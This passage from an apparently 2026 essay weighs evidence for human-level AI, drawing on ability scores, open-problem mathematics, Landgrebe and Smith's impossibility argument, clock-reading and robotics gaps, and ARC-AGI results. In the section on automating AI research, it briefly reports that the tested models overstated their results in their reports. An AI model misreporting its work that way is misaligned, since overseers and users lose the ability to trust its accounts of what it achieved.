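| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it starts each conversation afresh unless the surrounding software supplies notes from earlier ones.

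Exams like GPQA and MMMU mainly test knowledge, reading, mathematics, reasoning and, when they include images, vision. GPT-5 already had 40 of the 50 points for those five abilities. If it gained the other 10 and improved at nothing else, its total would be 67, so better exam results alone could not make it AGI under this definition.

Adding up the points lets strengths offset weaknesses, which suits a measure of average parity. A stricter rule would take the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 would get zero under that rule because one of its scores is zero. The definition requires parity on all ten abilities only for a full 100 points.

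*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definitions and rates this one highly for specifying which people it uses as the standard. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. Exam and repair benchmarks test only prompted performance, since someone other than the system always chooses the task.

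The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old. Newer models are much better at reading images and learning from practice, so they would probably score higher.

### Solving problems nobody had solved

The case for general human-level reasoning starts with breadth. The same model can answer university questions in 30 subjects, outscore specialists across three sciences and repair software in many programming languages, a range no individual in the human comparisons had. In 2026 AI also solved many open problems in mathematics, whose answers it could not have memorised because they didn't exist yet. This counts against the sceptics' objection that the models may have seen the benchmark answers, or something close to them, in training.

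In July, Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed by another such function. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1939. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced the result, and it had been verified by the next morning.

On 20 November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models that Anthropic used internally. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a particular function equals zero, and those locations determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

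OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. For 42%, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000, so this success did not depend on huge teams of agents.

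Only a minority of the AI results are counterexamples, single cases that break a rule and can sometimes be found by a long search with little insight. Leech and colleagues classed 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Some of the proofs also use known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as could be, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Using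 the trick on these problems was new, and mathematicians do much of their own work by finding new uses for known ideas.

These results came sooner than at least some experts had expected. In an interview with Epoch AI early in the year, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve.

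OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. The failures don't weaken the evidence that AI can do original mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, called even the results from before August an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. A 6% success rate would also be extraordinary for a person, since most mathematicians would solve none of the 4,000.

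It is harder to judge how much success in mathematics implies about other subjects. Mathematics is unusually easy to train on because proofs can be checked line by line. People also chose the problems and stated them precisely. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a theoretically faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting a signal into frequencies, but the speedup is too small to matter in practice. Aaronson expects the new ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them.

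Models' mathematical results in 2026 show that they can do more than retrieve answers they have seen. These results are strong evidence of expert-level reasoning in one large field, and some evidence of it in other fields where questions are clear and answers can be checked reliably.

### The argument that AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that no benchmark result could be a step towards AGI, because AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if we can obtain an adequate model of it. They also argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

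The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long history has the same averages as many separate histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05). But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 20 rounds, the average is 2.65 times the starting wealth, while the typical player has 35% of theirs. The average across players is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen to one player.

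The mathematical guarantees of machine learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so good results on past data can't guarantee good results in the future.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that models will fail, though. People often cope with new situations without one. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people cope, and say the brain can respond to such processes without preparation even though nobody can model them mathematically. The disagreement is about whether a machine needs a full model of the brain, or of its surroundings, to do what people do. Landgrebe and Smith also reject the reply that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is physical. Such a simulation would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

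Their case against benchmarks is separate from this theory and easier to test. It includes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose findings still cast doubt on gains near the top of the scale. It also includes an outdated comparison between scores above 70% on Verified and roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro. After some allowance for difficulty, they treat the gap as a sign that models can't handle new situations. But the best score on Pro's public tasks had reached 80.3% by June, four months before their essay. The low early scores on private company code would have supported their point better.

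They also argue that GPQA answers may have leaked into training data. Leaks are hard to rule out, but when researchers tested models on rewritten GPQA questions, the models did about as well as on the originals. Two other objections don't apply to these benchmarks. One is that models acting as judges prefer long, confident answers, but GPQA, MMMU and SWE-bench don't rely on such judges. The other is that companies privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best.

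Goodhart's law raises a more lasting concern. In its familiar form, it says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and all three benchmarks have been targets for years.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with fresh, held-out data will show that machines can't cope with material absent from their training. OpenAI's mathematics release, which came three days before the date on their essay, is strong evidence against the prediction as they word it. They could answer that their theory concerns open-ended environments, and that mathematics is what they call a logic system, whose behaviour explicit rules can capture. That answer would protect the theory, but then success on exams or software repairs could never count against it.

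They accept that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

### Superhuman at proofs, worse than people at clocks

Many researchers hold a view between these two and describe AI ability as "jagged", meaning it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that seem easier.

Reading an analogue clock is the standard example of a task that is easy for people but hard for models. ClockBench tests models on 180 clock faces. When it launched in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. The Decoder reported that every model failed on the same 61.7% of the clocks. The weakest models' errors were about as large as random guessing would produce.

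The best score had reached about 50% by March 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported a best score of 66.7% in September. The gap between people and the best model shrank from 76 points to 22 in a year. With 180 clocks, the newest score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the remaining gap is too large to be luck, even though the human baseline includes only five people.

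Trick questions reveal a different weakness. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the farmer has only a goat, the answer is a single crossing. Early chatbots often gave the long solution to the original puzzle, presumably because they had seen it so many times. These mistakes show that a fluent explanation can come from recall, but they are evidence only about the models that made them, so newer models need to be tested again.

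AI performance also differs greatly between computer use and physical work. Stanford HAI reports that agents' accuracy on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. Whether the robots' failures are evidence against general human-level reasoning depends on whether "reasoning" includes controlling a body, but people clearly use some reasoning to load a dishwasher.

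The most informative gap between models and humans may be in research, because it appears close to what models do best. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent an AI training method as effective as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the human method had raised a score from 40% to 60%, the models' methods would have raised it to 43% and 40.4%, respectively.

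The models also overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

Fable 5 settled a conjecture that had been open since 1939, yet it recovered almost none of the gain from one training method developed by humans. A likely reason is that mathematical arguments can be checked quickly and exactly, while training experiments are slow and noisy and can fail for many reasons. But the comparison uses a demanding baseline, because the human method is a published success and many researchers with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good. It also covers only one method. A fairer baseline would be the average result of several research teams given the same task.

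Models can improve quickly at tasks they do badly, so jaggedness isn't necessarily a permanent limit. Clock reading improved fivefold in a year. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. But well-known weaknesses attract developers' attention. If gaps close only after someone builds a benchmark for them, models will still have many gaps that nobody has measured. Improvement on weaknesses that no developer had worked on would be better evidence of general ability.

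### How ARC-AGI tests the learning of new rules

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure learning instead of acquired skill. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019. The nonprofit ARC Prize now runs the series and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which is a demanding form of learning parity.

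The first two versions use puzzles made of coloured grids. A puzzle might show three pairs of grids in which the second grid of each pair is the same as the first, but with every closed shape filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next. ARC-AGI-2 has harder rules than the first version.

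ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Before launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

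The table gives selected 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
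| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster than the table shows. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two earlier models.

Some of the rise comes from a change in the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. The July scores probably came from the standard harness, so the fairest comparison is between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

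The 37-point difference between the harnesses also fits the weakness that *A Definition of AGI* found in GPT-5. Astra could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it did much worse when it had to decide what to write down and remember. People can remember what they learn as they play, so the second harness may be the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and will report results from both.

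Astra's notes are good evidence that it worked out rules instead of trying moves at random. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In runs with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is fairly strict because it excludes players who gave up. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models, even after models could finish the games.

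People are still far cheaper than Astra, whose 99.9% run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand attempts. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently" as people depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations. Landgrebe and Smith's theory suggests the same objection, although their essay doesn't discuss ARC-AGI. A critic might add that developers can practise on the public games. The scored games are not public, so nobody can memorise them, but practice on similar games still helps with the format.

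Critics can also point to the differences between versions. GPT-5.6 scored close to the maximum on the first two tests but only 7.8% on the third, and Inkling 2 Small shows the same pattern. If the grid puzzles in the first two tests measured a general ability to learn rules, that ability should have helped more with the games in the third. Either the puzzles measure something narrower, or the games also require exploration and memory that the puzzles don't test. A fourth version might also start with low scores, which ARC Prize would regard as the purpose of the series, since it designs each test around what people can do and AI still can't.

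Learning also includes improving with practice, which Epoch AI tests with a complex board game in EBR-bench. Mantell and Stewart reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience on this test. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games, and that they improved almost as much as people did. This is more direct evidence about learning than any exam score, though it comes from only one board game.

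### What exam and repair scores could settle

Exam and repair scores can help most in judging whether models meet the standard of average parity. On many written tests with clear answers, leading models already do better than the people researchers have compared them with. But an overall average depends on which tasks it includes and how much each one counts, and test scores can't show which choice is right. Current models would come out above people on a list made up mostly of exams, but they might not on a list that gave equal weight to housework, clock reading and keeping a client happy.

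GPQA and SWE-bench test a model only after its training is over, so measuring whether it matches humans at learning requires a different kind of test. A repair benchmark could be adapted for this, for instance by giving a model 50 issues from an unfamiliar project in order and checking whether it does better on the last ten than on the first ten. Engineers new to the project would have to work through the same issues for comparison.

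A single well-measured failure is enough to disprove complete parity with humans, and the clock scores were such a failure in September. Epoch AI's trial of its own office tasks also counts against complete parity if the standard is a competent employee, but less clearly if the standard is what most people can do.

Proving complete parity is much harder. Suppose researchers could draw 100 tasks at random from everything most people can do, and a model matched people on all of them. A model that fell short on 3% of all such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of this result (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the test couldn't rule out a shortfall of that size. Existing benchmarks can't show even that a model matches people on about 97% of tasks, because their makers chose tasks that a computer can present and grade instead of sampling at random.
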